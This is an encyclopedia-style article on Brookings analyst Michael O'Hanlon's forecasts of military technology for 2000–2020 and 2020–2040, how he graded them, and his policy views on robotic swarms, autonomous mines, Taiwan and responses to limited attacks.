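# Michael O'Hanlon on Military AI and Forecasting the Technology of Future War

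## The first forecast and how O'Hanlon graded it, 1989–2018

Michael E. O'Hanlon is an American defense analyst at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. In 2000 and 2018, he published forecasts of how far military technology would advance over the following 20 years, and he graded the first before publishing the second. He has a bachelor's degree in physics, a master's in engineering and a 1991 doctorate in public and international affairs, all from Princeton. He was an analyst at the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of government programs for Congress, from 1989 to 1994, and then went to Brookings. According to Brookings' *Michael O'Hanlon* page, he now directs research in its Foreign Policy program, holds the Philip H. Knight Chair in Defense and Strategy, runs the Strobe Talbott Center for Security, Strategy, and Technology, and teaches at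 Columbia and Georgetown. He sat on the Defense Policy Board, an outside panel that advises the Pentagon, from 2021 to 2025. He also consulted briefly for the company Forum AI in the spring of 2026, until April.

### The revolution that advocates expected

O'Hanlon wrote the 2000 forecast to test the theory that a "revolution in military affairs" (RMA) had begun or was within reach. An RMA is a change in technology, organization and tactics so large that older ways of fighting become obsolete. The usual examples are blitzkrieg, aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, all from the Second World War. Many American analysts adopted the theory after the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait with the help of stealth aircraft and guided bombs. According to *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Pentagon's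 Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, decided early in the 1990s that an RMA was probably starting, and Pentagon leaders soon agreed.

Congress then ordered an independent review by the National Defense Panel. *Transforming Defense* (1997), the panel's report, said that "we are on the cusp of a military revolution" driven by information technology. The panel expected forces to find and track far more targets, over a larger area and for longer, and to pass the information on much faster. A force that could do this, it said, would lift a good part of the "fog of war."

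In the opening chapter of his book, which Brookings (2016) has put online, O'Hanlon reduced claims of this sort to four technological premises:

- Computers and electronics would make major advances in weapons possible.
- Sensors would make the battlefield "transparent."
- Vehicles, ships, rockets and aircraft would become drastically lighter, faster, stealthier and more fuel-efficient.
- New kinds of weapon, such as space weapons and directed-energy beams, would come into wide use.

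O'Hanlon accepted the premise about computers. He thought the premises about sensors and vehicles were wrong, or at least badly overstated. He was also skeptical about the new weapons, but granted that it was early to judge.

Much of the disagreement is over how far to extend Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months. At that pace it grows between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold in 20 years. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000–2020* (2018), O'Hanlon recalled that advocates tended to claim a comparable pace for bioengineering, rocketry and ground combat vehicles. That is partly fair to the panel, whose members credited the coming revolution to information technology in particular but also wrote that new technologies in general arrived in a cycle of about eighteen months, a figure from the computer industry. The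 extrapolation matters a great deal because some technologies improve far more slowly. By O'Hanlon's later count, the horsepower that a car engine delivers for its size rose by roughly a third between 2000 and 2018.

The panel wanted $5 billion to $10 billion a year for transformation. If savings on bases and procurement could not cover that, its members saw a choice among canceling weapons, shrinking the force, lowering readiness and doing less peacekeeping. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Call It Transformation* reported that the most frequently mentioned candidates for cuts were military bases and airpower. The panel had questioned the planned purchases of the F-22, the Joint Strike Fighter and the F/A-18E/F. In a 2021 essay for Defense News, O'Hanlon wrote that some advocates went further and would have taken combat units "offline" to test prototypes, or reduced the American presence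 overseas.

O'Hanlon also wanted to buy fewer fighters. He proposed cuts of up to two-thirds in programs such as the F-22 and F/A-18E/F, as the naval officer James FitzSimonds (2001) noted in a review of *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare*. His reason was nearly the reverse of the panel's. If aircraft are improving slowly, he reasoned, the ones in service will not soon be obsolete, and the Pentagon can spend on electronics, communications and research instead. He thought this would fit within existing budgets and leave American forces in Korea, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans where they were. He and the panel disagreed less about fighters than about whether to pay for a possible future force by weakening the current one.

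### How the forecast worked

*Beware the "RMA'nia!"*, O'Hanlon's Brookings paper from the late 1990s, put the burden of proof on those who claimed a revolution in military affairs was under way. The United States was spending more than $30 billion a year on military research, and since the 1940s its forces had adopted helicopters, laser-guided bombs, reconnaissance satellites and stealth. O'Hanlon considered fast change normal and saw no clear sign that it had sped up. He also doubted that better networks would help much where the sensors feeding them could not find the enemy. During the American operation in Mogadishu in 1992–94, U.S. forces spotted and targeted only about 2 of 60 mortars in time to destroy them. He argued that the debate needed a detailed look at specific technologies.

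That became the plan of O'Hanlon's *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare* (2000). He divided military technology into 29 kinds in four groups: sensors; computers and communications; projectiles, propulsion and platforms (the vehicles, ships and aircraft that carry weapons); and other weapons. For each kind, he asked what basic physics permits and read the scientific, engineering and defense literature to see how quickly research was moving. He then asked outside experts, including some at the major weapons laboratories, to respond to his estimates, and assigned a grade.

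The grade refers to deployable technology, meaning what forces can field by the forecast date, as opposed to what a laboratory can demonstrate. There are three:

- **Moderate:** performance (speed, range, lethality and so on) improves by a few percent, or at most a couple of tens of percent.
- **High:** forces do existing tasks far better, by perhaps 50 to 100 percent where anyone can measure it.
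- **Revolutionary:** forces can do important battlefield tasks that they could not even attempt before.

O'Hanlon calls these terms subjective and somewhat imprecise. For example, a gain of a third, like the car engine's, falls in a gap between "moderate" and "high."

O'Hanlon chose a 20-year horizon because major weapons take about that long to develop, which means much of what forces will field in two decades is already in a laboratory. In 2000, engineers were already researching, and often prototyping, the F-35 fighter, the Virginia-class submarine and the Ford-class carrier, so O'Hanlon concedes that "predictions" is almost too grand a word for what he said about such platforms.

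He expected the objection that military establishments create revolutions deliberately, and that a survey of inventions misses this. He largely agreed, but replied that at least one major new weapon had been central to each of the ten military revolutions since 1300 listed by Andrew Krepinevich, a leading RMA advocate who also sat on the panel. If so, new technology is close to a necessary condition for a revolution, and a survey that finds little of it lowers the odds of one but cannot rule it out. One or two fast-moving fields might be enough if someone used them to link existing weapons in a new way. O'Hanlon acknowledged this possibility and then mostly set it aside.

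FitzSimonds found the projections reasonable but thought they relied too heavily on newspapers and trade periodicals such as *Army Times*. He also objected that O'Hanlon had not named the experts he consulted, disclosed whether they agreed with him, or set out his own qualifications. O'Hanlon's degrees partly answer the last objection, but the one about the experts stands. Anyone can repeat the physics and the reading, as O'Hanlon wrote in *Defense News*, but his conversations with the laboratories depended on his contacts, and readers cannot check them.

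### Why the oceans would stay opaque

O'Hanlon's method is strongest in his treatment of submarines. Some analysts in the 1990s expected new sensors to make the oceans "transparent," which would have exposed submarines, the hardest major weapons to find.

Radar, infrared cameras and ordinary cameras all detect electromagnetic radiation, which water absorbs. O'Hanlon put the limit of its reach at 100 to 200 meters of depth at most. Blue-green light is the only visible light that could realistically pass 100 meters, and ultraviolet light and x-rays do worse. He allowed a partial exception for extremely low frequency radio waves, which reach several times deeper than light. More computing power cannot overcome these limits, because the water absorbs the signal before it reaches the sensor.

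Sound travels well in water, but O'Hanlon thought sonar was a mature technology with no large improvement in sight. He graded it moderate in 2000 and kept that grade in 2018. The maker of a sonar for the U.S. Navy's new Littoral Combat Ship called its technology "very mature" and dated the first version to the early 1990s. Prominent active sonars, which send out a pulse and detect the echo, still often had detection ranges under ten kilometers. In 2006 a Chinese submarine surfaced about five miles from an American aircraft carrier that had not detected it. Submarines were probably growing quieter faster than sonar was growing more sensitive.

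The argument is more secure about light and radio than about sonar. The limit on light and radio is permanent, but the judgment about sonar rests on one period's research and concerns only what a single sensor can detect. O'Hanlon noted in 2018 that better signal processing and robots carrying many more sensors were already improving sonar, though gradually. If the oceans do become more transparent, it will more likely be through this combination of technologies, which he had graded separately.

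### The regrading

In 2000 O'Hanlon expected revolutionary change in 2 of the 29 technologies, high change in 8 and moderate change in 19. He reviewed the list in 2018, near the end of the forecast period.

| Grade in 2000 | Technologies | O'Hanlon's grade in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary (2) | Computer hardware, computer software | Revolutionary |
| High (8) | Robotics | Revolutionary |
| | Chemical sensors, biological sensors, radio communications, laser communications, radio-frequency weapons, nonlethal weapons, biological weapons | Moderate |
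| Moderate (19) | Radar and radio sensors, missiles | High |
| | The other 17, among them sonar, jet engines, ships, armor, stealth and lasers | Moderate |

Nineteen grades stayed the same and ten changed. Most of the downgrades were for technologies whose promising research had not reached the field. The Pentagon's main chemical detector still used technology from around 2000, and a biological detector that the Department of Homeland Security was prototyping needed up to 15 minutes to identify a fairly narrow range of germs. Soldiers and police still relied on guns, although O'Hanlon had hoped for nonlethal alternatives. The grade for radar rose, apparently because better algorithms had made it possible to pick out moving vehicles from orbit. The grade for missiles also rose; some air-to-air missiles could now reach 200 miles, compared with a little over 100 for the Phoenix missile of the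 1970s.

O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus, "at the risk of provoking hecklers." In the companion paper, O'Hanlon (2018) judged that his estimates were mostly correct and stressed that, robotics aside, none of the technologies he had graded below revolutionary turned out to be revolutionary.

O'Hanlon's table also allows a less flattering comparison. All eight of his "high" grades were wrong by his own later judgment. Someone who had written "moderate" in every row, without any physics or reading, would have matched 24 of the 29 final grades, while O'Hanlon matched 19. That person would also have missed all three revolutions, two of which O'Hanlon caught. Which forecast is better depends on how much weight large errors get. O'Hanlon's ten errors were each off by one grade, for a total of ten. The all-"moderate" forecast would have been off by a total of eight, including two for each revolution.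 If the errors are squared to give large ones more weight, O'Hanlon does better, with a total of 10 against 14. Giving large errors more weight seems right, since everybody in the debate feared missing a revolution. But the two revolutions he caught were in computing, where the advocates expected the same thing and Moore's law had held since 1965.

His dispute with the RMA advocates was about the other 27 technologies, and the regrading supports him there, since 24 of them changed only moderately. It also suggests that he had conceded too much to the advocates, because seven of his ten errors were too optimistic. On his own evidence, he had expected too much of chemical detectors, battlefield lasers for communication and nonlethal weapons. The survey was good at identifying technologies that would hardly change, but its middle grade was close to useless.

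All of this takes O'Hanlon's 2018 grades as given, but they depend heavily on judgment. Infrared detectors, for example, had up to 100 times as many pixels as 20 years earlier. He left their row, which also covers visible and ultraviolet light, at moderate because infrared still cannot pass through water, soil or metal, though he acknowledged that the grade was debatable. A grader who gave more weight to the pixel gains could have marked it high under the same definitions. In his favor, O'Hanlon marked down seven of his own forecasts and published the table used for these calculations, which suggests he was not trying to flatter himself.

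In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources, with 33 of them drawn from O'Hanlon's book. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1. They counted a forecast as true if anyone in a technologically developed country had a tested and qualified system, had put one on sale or had one in even experimental use. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for information technologies and 0.65 for physical ones such as guns and vehicles. O'Hanlon's table shows the reverse pattern, with 8 of 10 grades standing for projectiles, propulsion and platforms, but only 2 of 4 for computers and communications. The two tests measure different things, and it is easier to foresee that ships will improve slowly than which new gun will exist. Kott and Perconti also published no separate score for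 O'Hanlon, and they had to remove his extensive discussion of uncertainty to get statements they could score. Their result is therefore weak evidence about his grades, though it supports the idea that 20-year forecasting can work.

### Robotics and cyber vulnerability

Neither exercise counts developments the forecaster never thought to list, and one of the two failures O'Hanlon singles out, the vulnerability of military computers to attack, was missing from his list. He predicted the extraordinary improvement in computers but did not adequately foresee that armed forces would build them into nearly everything they operate, with little thought for how an enemy might break into them. By 2017 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, could find virtually no major American weapon whose computer systems anyone could confidently vouch for. O'Hanlon thinks this may be the most consequential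 development of the period. The omission does not lower his score in the tally of 29, which is one more reason to treat the A-minus with caution.

His other failure was robotics, which he had graded high. His book did anticipate military robots, and it is one of the sources to which Kott and Perconti trace the forecast that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. But he underrated how far several improvements would reinforce one another. Processors became small and cheap enough to guide an aircraft, and other components shrank too. In the wars after September 11, 2001, American commanders hunting al-Qaida wanted aircraft that they could risk losing and that drew less political attention, so they had strong reasons to arm drones and keep improving them.

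O'Hanlon explained both cases by concluding that it is much easier to forecast progress in a single technology than to foresee how military organizations will combine several. The organizations were inventive with drones, because lives depended on it, but careless with computer security, and a list of separate technologies can't account for either response.

This admission is more serious than the A-minus suggests, because combination was central to the case he had set out to test. In his paper of the late 1990s, he had named the linking of existing technologies as one way that revolutions happen, citing blitzkrieg and carrier aviation, and had described a school of advocates who expected the next revolution to come from the way weapons worked together. He still used the same survey and its three grades for his second forecast, though he allowed that computing, robotics and artificial intelligence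 might make the years from 2020 to 2040 "somewhat more revolutionary than the last two" decades.

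## The 2018 forecast for 2020–2040 and its picture of AI at war

O'Hanlon published his second forecast, *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, in September 2018. He kept the first forecast's 20-year horizon, three grades and 29 categories, and added ten categories. Four of the new ones concern computing: AI and big data, offensive cyber operations, quantum computing, and networked "internet of things" systems. The others are battery-powered engines, satellites, chemical weapons, nanomaterials, 3D printing and human enhancement.

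That should make 39, but his table has 38 rows. The missing one is long-range kinetic energy weapons, which appears in the old table that O'Hanlon reprinted in *The Senkaku Paradox* (2019), his book about limited wars with Russia and China. The overlap among the other rows matters much more than this omission. A drone swarm depends on computer hardware, software, AI, radio, networking, batteries and robotics, and each of these has its own row. One advance in chips could raise several grades at once, so the number of fast-moving rows is a poor measure of how broad a revolution would be.

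In his closing summary, O'Hanlon sorts the technologies into looser groups:

| Pace expected for 2020–2040 | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Fast-moving, with breakthroughs | Computers, robotics, AI and big data |
| May advance very fast | Lasers, reusable rockets, hypersonic missiles, rail guns, unmanned submarines, biological pathogens, nanomaterials |
| Unlikely to change dramatically | Most sensors, most major vehicles, most technology underlying nuclear and chemical weapons |

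The middle group is the least settled. Earlier in the paper, O'Hanlon considers a 25 percent cut in launch costs a realistic goal for reusable rockets. He is skeptical of larger savings, such as SpaceX's claim that its Falcon Heavy would cost over 75 percent less than the older Delta IV. A 25 percent improvement is barely more than moderate on his own scale, yet he lists reusable rockets among the technologies that may advance very fast. He also includes quantum computing in the table, with almost no argument for its rating. He mentions that the Pentagon spends money on it, and later doubts that it would reveal submarines by their wakes.

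### Computing, AI and robotics

O'Hanlon expected computers to keep improving quickly even if Moore's law slowed. By his figures, a chip held about 10 million transistors in 2000 and more than a billion by 2015 or so. At that rate, capacity would double roughly every 27 months and grow 400- to 500-fold over 20 years, less than half the increase expected under Moore's law. His argument doesn't depend on the faster pace, because he thought existing computing power had huge undeveloped potential. For example, software could automatically combine data from many small satellites, so that losing one large satellite would matter less.

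The same progress creates weaknesses. American forces had come to rely on moving vast amounts of data around the battlefield, which al-Qaida and the Taliban could not disrupt. China or Russia could jam the radios, hack their software, or attack satellites and undersea cables. Smaller electronics are also easier to damage with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion at high altitude. O'Hanlon thought a country might use cyberattacks to achieve dramatic success at the start of a war, even if it remained exposed to retaliation. He did not estimate how likely this was, because much of the evidence is secret, the flaws keep changing, and he doubted that even people with access to classified information could be sure.

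His three grades measure only gains, so they suit this problem poorly. The new row for offensive cyber operations partly fixes this, since it also indicates how much defenders stand to lose. By 2022, vulnerability had become O'Hanlon's main theme. *Military Innovation and Technological Change*, an update that year drawn largely from the forecast, argues that an established superpower should worry about a paralyzing first blow at least as much as it pursues new ways to attack.

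O'Hanlon described AI systems as computers that learn by trial and error, using some form of feedback on when they are right, and then apply what they have learned to new data. His examples were Project Maven, a Pentagon program, and software that picks out missiles in photographs or people in crowds. He rated the odds of major breakthroughs by 2040 as high. The Pentagon's annual spending on AI, big data, quantum computing and related work had risen from $5.6 billion in 2012 to $7.4 billion in 2017, and senior officials considered these fields central to American strategy.

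This argument is much weaker than the one O'Hanlon had made about submarines. Seawater absorbs light, but he identified no comparable limit on what software can learn, so the physics that made his method persuasive offers little support here. His remaining evidence is mostly money and official enthusiasm, and the RMA advocates of the 1990s could have cited official enthusiasm too. His examples also involve only recognizing things, while the larger effects he expected would come from robots that act on what they recognize.

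O'Hanlon had better evidence for robotics because he could cite prices and equipment in service. The Pentagon already owned some 20,000 unmanned vehicles. A drone that could fly for 10 hours and 100 kilometers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a quadcopter with a range of about a kilometer cost hundreds. A $100,000 underwater glider had recently crossed the Atlantic, and he cited concepts that might cut the cost of such craft to a tenth.

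At these prices, armed forces can afford swarms. Small robots could share information about the enemy and concentrate their attacks where defenses are weakest. O'Hanlon called this "hyperwar", a word he borrowed from John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain. They chose it to convey the speed and intensity of such combat. O'Hanlon thought this speed would give armed forces a reason to let some machines decide when to fire. But he did not estimate how fast the fighting would be or how long a human decision would take, so it is hard to judge how strong that reason is.

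O'Hanlon also argued that some drones would probably survive any defense that could not clear a whole area. That seems right, but the damage would depend on how many survive and what they attack. If a defense stops 95 of 100 drones, the remaining five might destroy several parked jets but do little to a dispersed brigade. Swarms could also help defenders, and O'Hanlon suggested that the United States might use them to shield Seoul from North Korean artillery fire.

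O'Hanlon was more cautious about the timing of a general-purpose robot soldier. In 2018 he cited General Paul Selva, then the second-ranking American officer, who thought the United States could be about a decade away from the ability to build a robot that decides when to shoot and whom to kill. In the update, O'Hanlon judged that such a robot was probably still close to a decade away, although half of Selva's decade had passed.

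### Where physics still sets the pace

For most sensors, the forecast rests on limits that better computers cannot remove. Radar needs a nearly straight line to its target, so the curve of the Earth hides anything too far away. O'Hanlon gives a rule for this distance: in miles, it is about 90 times the square root of the radar's altitude. The rule follows from a right triangle whose sides are the Earth's radius *R* and the line of sight *d*, and whose longest side is *R* plus the altitude *h*:

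*d*² = (*R* + *h*)² − *R*² = 2*Rh* + *h*²

The Earth's diameter, 2*R*, is about 8,000 miles, and *h*² is small enough to ignore, so the distance is the square root of 8,000*h*, or about 89 times the square root of *h*. An aircraft 9 miles up can see a ship about 270 miles away, and a satellite at 400 miles can see about 1,800 miles. The bending of radar waves in the atmosphere can extend this distance by up to 30 percent at some wavelengths, but otherwise a radar must be higher to see farther.

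Ships face a similar obstacle, because drag grows faster than speed. In ChinaTalk's *War in Taiwan*, an interview about his forecasts, O'Hanlon said he was surprised that large warships in the Second World War reached 28 to 30 knots and that today's reach about 35. A proposed 55-knot transport ship would need four to eight times the power of existing ones to carry a quarter of the payload. For transport aircraft, he expected improvements of 10 to 25 percent.

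Some of these judgments are closer calls than they look. O'Hanlon cites an engine expert who projected gains of 2 to 5 percent in each of a dozen or so elements of an engine's functioning, and concludes that this is significant but not revolutionary. If twelve such gains multiplied together, the total would be between 27 and 80 percent, or from nearly moderate to well inside high. He also describes a low-frequency sonar that might extend detection ranges up to tenfold in some circumstances, though the unclassified research concerned schools of fish. He still expected submarines to keep their advantage in most waters, since they too are getting quieter. That is a reasonable judgment about the contest between submarines and sonar, but the grade is supposed to measure the performance of sonar.

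### How much of a revolution

O'Hanlon concluded that the years from 2020 to 2040 seemed likely to change the character of war significantly more than the previous two decades had. He wrote that the revolution in military affairs "may be back," but that the separate advances "may or may not add up to a revolution." He thought a revolution was more plausible because China and Russia could now afford to compete with the West in military innovation.

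The forecast uses "revolutionary" in two senses. As a grade, it requires only important new abilities, but elsewhere in the paper revolutionary change also makes old weapons and tactics obsolete. Robotics met the first standard between 2000 and 2020 but, by O'Hanlon's own account, not the second. He wrote in *The Senkaku Paradox* that drones and miniature satellites had mattered in niches but had generally not displaced older systems. AI and robotics could therefore be "revolutionary" on his scale without making tanks and piloted aircraft obsolete.

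In *Putting the digital revolution in context* (2021), an essay for Defense News, O'Hanlon was wary of predicting change on the scale of the Second World War because nuclear weapons would still deter major wars and because precision strike and robotics, which he dated from cruise missiles, were already about 30 years old. The second reason is weak, since airplanes were also more than 30 years old when they transformed naval warfare in the 1940s. By 2022 he had narrowed the claim, writing that if a revolution came by 2040, digital technology would drive it.

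None of these statements includes a probability. "May or may not" is compatible with every outcome, and "seems likely" could mean 55 percent or 90 percent. If O'Hanlon had given a revolution by 2040 a 30 percent chance, readers could compare that with others' estimates and track any revisions he made.

Other forecasters made firmer predictions than O'Hanlon, some expecting more change and some less. Hammes wrote in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap* (2020) that small, smart, cheap weapons "will fundamentally change the character of war." *Defense Technology Strategy* (2020), from the Washington research institute CNAS, agreed with O'Hanlon that digital technology was growing fastest. But it advised the Pentagon to expect only incremental advances in hypersonic and directed-energy weapons, while O'Hanlon thought both might advance very fast. ODNI, the office that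 oversees American intelligence agencies, expected new weapons to make combat potentially deadlier, though not necessarily more decisive.

The disagreement about robotics is more basic. O'Hanlon expected robotics to be among the leading technologies throughout 2020–2040. Project Ploughshares' literature review, *The future of global conflict*, concluded that regulation, ethical norms and technical constraints would probably hold back military uses of autonomy and robotics until 2035–2040 or later, while AI and data analysis would be mature by 2030. The review also found that disruption is most likely where militaries combine two or more technologies.

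### A Baltic war with robotic mines

O'Hanlon worked through one such combination in *The role of AI in future warfare*, an essay Brookings published in November 2018. In his scenario, set sometime before 2040, Russian troops without insignia attack a farming village in eastern Estonia or Latvia, hoping to divide NATO. Russia occupies part of the country on the pretext of defending Russian speakers there. The United States has pledged to defend both countries, but driving the Russians out could require a deployment on the scale of the 1991 Gulf War, and Russia would try to stop the reinforcements from arriving.

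The essay draws on *The Senkaku Paradox*, whose choice of cases Pavel Baev of the Peace Research Institute Oslo questioned in a review. He thought a Chinese move against Taiwan went beyond the limited, quick seizures the book covers, and that a Russian landing on Norway's Svalbard islands might have been a better example. He also noted that the short text left little room to discuss how military technology would develop.

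Robots give Russia several ways to interfere. Quadcopters, each carrying a few kilograms of explosives, could destroy jets on NATO airfields. Lasers might protect a base, but their power falls with the square of the distance, so a swarm could wait out of range and attack aircraft as they took off or landed. Other robots could scatter anti-tank munitions over the roads to Poland and the Baltic states. For comparison, O'Hanlon's essay cites a 1998 study by the research organization RAND, in which some 10,000 weapons costing several billion dollars would halt an Iraqi armored attack on Saudi Arabia.

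O'Hanlon's most detailed example is an unmanned underwater vehicle with sensors and an explosive charge, which would act as a mobile mine. NATO might have to look for hundreds or thousands of them, rather than the couple of dozen Russian submarines it would hunt today. If NATO cleared a gap in the minefield, the remaining devices could move to close it. Mines have caused most U.S. Navy ship losses since the Second World War, and in recent decades the navy has coped mainly by avoiding waters that might contain them.

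### The estimate for Riga

O'Hanlon estimated how many unmanned underwater vehicles (UUVs) it would take to close the port of Riga, the Latvian capital. The approach is about 40 miles wide. He assumed a line of devices three to five miles offshore, where the water is at least 100 feet deep and a submerged object is hard to see.

O'Hanlon based each device's reach on the American Mark 48 torpedo, which can typically lock on to a target from 4,000 yards, or about 2.3 miles. Counting both directions, one device covers about 4.5 miles, so nine could just cover the approach. He instead spaced them a mile apart, which takes 40 devices and puts four or five within reach of any ship that crosses. Allowing for several lines, he arrived at 200 to 500 UUVs, enough for five to twelve, at a cost of "no more than several hundred million dollars."

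This estimate depends on the 4,000-yard range, which is the reach of a fast torpedo. A slow UUV that has to collide with its target can catch only ships that come close. If it moved at a quarter of a ship's speed, it could intercept the ship only if the ship's course passed within a quarter of the lock-on range, or about 0.6 miles. Each line would then offer roughly one chance to hit a ship, instead of the four or five that O'Hanlon's spacing implied. Shallow water is also often noisy, as he pointed out in the forecast, which makes it harder to detect a vessel by sound. Five or more lines would still be dangerous, but by a much smaller margin.

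His allowance for losses is generous by comparison. He suggested multiplying the basic requirement by two, three or four to cover malfunctions and NATO's mine clearing. If three-quarters of the devices were lost, 200 would shrink to 50, slightly more than one full line, and 500 to 125, about three lines. The extra devices would compensate for scattered losses, but not for a software fault shared by every device or for NATO destroying them all in storage.

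Each device would cost around $1 million. O'Hanlon pointed to drug smugglers, who a decade earlier could build a partly submerged boat with a 10-ton payload for less than that. But such a boat lacks a torpedo's speed and guidance system, so he may have combined the reach of one machine with the price of another. At $5 million each, 500 devices would cost $2.5 billion. Russia could probably still afford that, but the devices would not be as cheap as he described.

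A 2013 RAND study had rated the maturity of such systems between 1 and 3 on a nine-point scale. O'Hanlon replied that the components, such as automated sensors, were largely available. But he also says that predicting how armed forces will combine components is the hardest part of forecasting, and the Riga estimate is such a prediction.

NATO would also respond. It could try to destroy the UUVs before Russia released them, but O'Hanlon imagined them setting out from Kaliningrad, so this would mean attacking Russian territory and widening the war. It could also send its own robots to hunt the UUVs, or jam their communications. If it jammed them, the UUVs might change position periodically without knowing where the gaps were, and rely on their numbers. Clearing even ordinary mines can be slow. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge estimated that it would take a month or more in the Persian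 Gulf, though a critic thought her estimate might be too high for simple mines.

NATO could also avoid the Baltic Sea by landing American, British and Canadian forces in France, the Netherlands or Germany and moving them east by road and rail. O'Hanlon thought that this might eventually work, and that NATO would still be favored to win a non-nuclear war. He worried about the delay and the forces' exposure along the way, but most of all that Russia might attack because it doubted NATO's willingness to try. The minefield could therefore be useful to Russia without defeating NATO, but its value would then depend on what Russian leaders believe about NATO's resolve, which the arithmetic doesn't measure.

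O'Hanlon concluded that robotics and AI could have a central role in war by 2040 "even without anything resembling a terminator." His Riga example supports this better for robotics than for AI. None of the numbers in the estimate depend on how intelligent the devices are, and if NATO jammed their communications, they could no longer share information and would stop being a swarm in the strict sense. AI would matter mainly for recognizing a troop transport among other ships and deciding when to strike. A mine that makes that decision alone is an autonomous weapon even if it doesn't resemble a robot soldier, and O'Hanlon thought it implausible that arms control would prevent countries from building such weapons.

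## China, autonomous weapons and the risk of war: his policy views since 2018

In his 2018 forecast, O'Hanlon named China, ahead of Russia, as the West's main new rival in military innovation. He thought it "far from clear" that the United States would lead in AI, and he repeated warnings that China, Russia or both might soon take the lead. He reasoned that the leader in AI would also lead in military robots.

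Eight years later, the United States still leads in AI, but narrowly. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) reports estimates that Chinese open models, which anyone can download, trail the best American systems by three to seven months. CNAS (2026) recommends that Washington restrict exports of chip-making equipment as well as chips, to "maintain and extend" the lead. So the warnings were premature about China and badly wrong about Russia. O'Hanlon's wording was safer, since "far from clear" fits either a narrow American or a narrow Chinese lead.

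His inference from AI to robots is harder to defend. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months hardly matters to armed forces that need years to adopt a new system. Kyle Chan (2026), O'Hanlon's colleague at Brookings, told Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use rather than build AI with general human-level ability. A country slightly behind in the best models could still field better drones if it makes them cheaply and trains its forces well.

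Some writers are more alarmed than O'Hanlon. Quillette's *China Is Ready for the Next War. America Is Not* (2026), a review of a book by the defense analyst Seth Jones, predicts that robotics and AI will matter as much in the next great-power war as radar and jet propulsion did in the Second World War. O'Hanlon wrote in USA Today in October 2021 that Americans should not write off their dominance yet. The Belfer Center's *Great Military Rivalry*, a Harvard study that argued American military primacy had ended, cited his article as an example of the opposite view.

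### Taiwan and the problem of submarines

O'Hanlon's work on Taiwan mostly concerns a blockade. In Asia Experts Forum's *Dr. Michael O'Hanlon on Potential Military Conflict over Taiwan*, he described a partial blockade, in which Chinese submarines discourage enough shipping to hurt Taiwan's economy without cutting the island off. He thought China came close to this in August 2022, when it fired missiles near Taiwan after a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the U.S. House of Representatives.

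He also tried to calculate who would win if an American-led coalition fought to break a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. For Brookings' *Can China take Taiwan*, he combined simple combat models with a step-by-step scenario and estimated plausible upper and lower limits on how well each side's command networks, submarines, missiles and missile defenses would perform. China won under one credible set of assumptions and the coalition won under another, so he concluded that the outcome "may be too close to call." He had to consider a wide range of assumptions because, as he told ChinaTalk, neither China nor the United States has tested its technologies in high-end combat for decades. A range that wide would make almost any war look undecided.

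An essay in the Mail & Guardian, based on the Brookings analysis, argues that current trends in technology favor China in a blockade but not in an invasion. Precise missiles and better sensors make ships, ports and airfields easier to hit. In a blockade China would mostly be shooting at such targets, while in an invasion it would have to send its own ships across the strait.

O'Hanlon's views on physics influence his policy most in the case of submarines. Seawater hides Chinese submarines, so the coalition could not count on finding them at sea. Brookings' *An asymmetric defense of Taiwan* (2021) concludes that the only truly reliable response would be to attack them in port when they refuel and rearm, which means bombing mainland China. The same applies to China's more than one thousand precision missiles, many of which would get through American defenses in a mass attack. AI has not removed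 the difficulty of finding submarines, and Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (September 2026) finds that the laws of physics still keep the seas "far from transparent."

Taiwan is where O'Hanlon most fears the paralyzing first blow he warned about in 2022, and he wants more resilient American systems to prevent it. He told ChinaTalk in January 2023 that no rival doubts the United States has enough firepower, but that a rival might hope to knock out American command networks, ports and airfields for long enough to take the island. He compared this to Japan's plan in 1941 to cripple the Pacific fleet and hope Americans would decide a long war was not worth it.

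### How to answer a small attack

In *The Senkaku Paradox*, O'Hanlon asked what the United States should do if China or Russia seized a small piece of territory covered by an American defense treaty. The title refers to islands in the East China Sea that both Japan and China claim. If China occupied one, a large counterattack could start a war between nuclear powers over an uninhabited island. Doing nothing would break a promise to Japan and might invite a bigger attack. His other two cases are a Russian seizure of a Baltic village and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, which no such treaty covers.

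O'Hanlon's answer is "asymmetric defense." The United States and its allies would impose sanctions on the attacker's banks, energy and transport, reinforce the area around the seized territory, and if necessary strike economic targets such as pipelines or tankers far from the original fight. The immediate aim is to deter further aggression. Recovering the territory by force would be a last resort, and he hoped economic pressure would eventually bring it back. In the Taiwan case, the coalition could put pressure on China without bombing its ports, which avoids the submarine problem.

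In *Global Flashpoints and the Risks of Escalation* (2019), Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security studies, welcomed the search for a middle course but doubted that it would remain one. He asked why Chinese or Russian leaders would accept attacks on their energy supply as fair punishment. By O'Hanlon's own estimate, his plan to stop Chinese oil imports from the Persian Gulf would need four to six American aircraft carriers, and Klare thought it would probably start a major naval conflict. Klare also wanted more on diplomacy, such as an arrangement for sharing authority over the Senkakus.

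This objection is strong, and O'Hanlon's later writing answers it only indirectly. In 2021 he still recommended attacking China-bound shipping in the Indian Ocean in response to a blockade. In the ChinaTalk interview, he defended economic warfare as a proportionate response that would not risk the destruction of New York to save one of the Senkakus. That shows why a full counterattack is a bad idea, as Klare already accepted, but it does not show that China would treat the loss of its oil as a limited measure.

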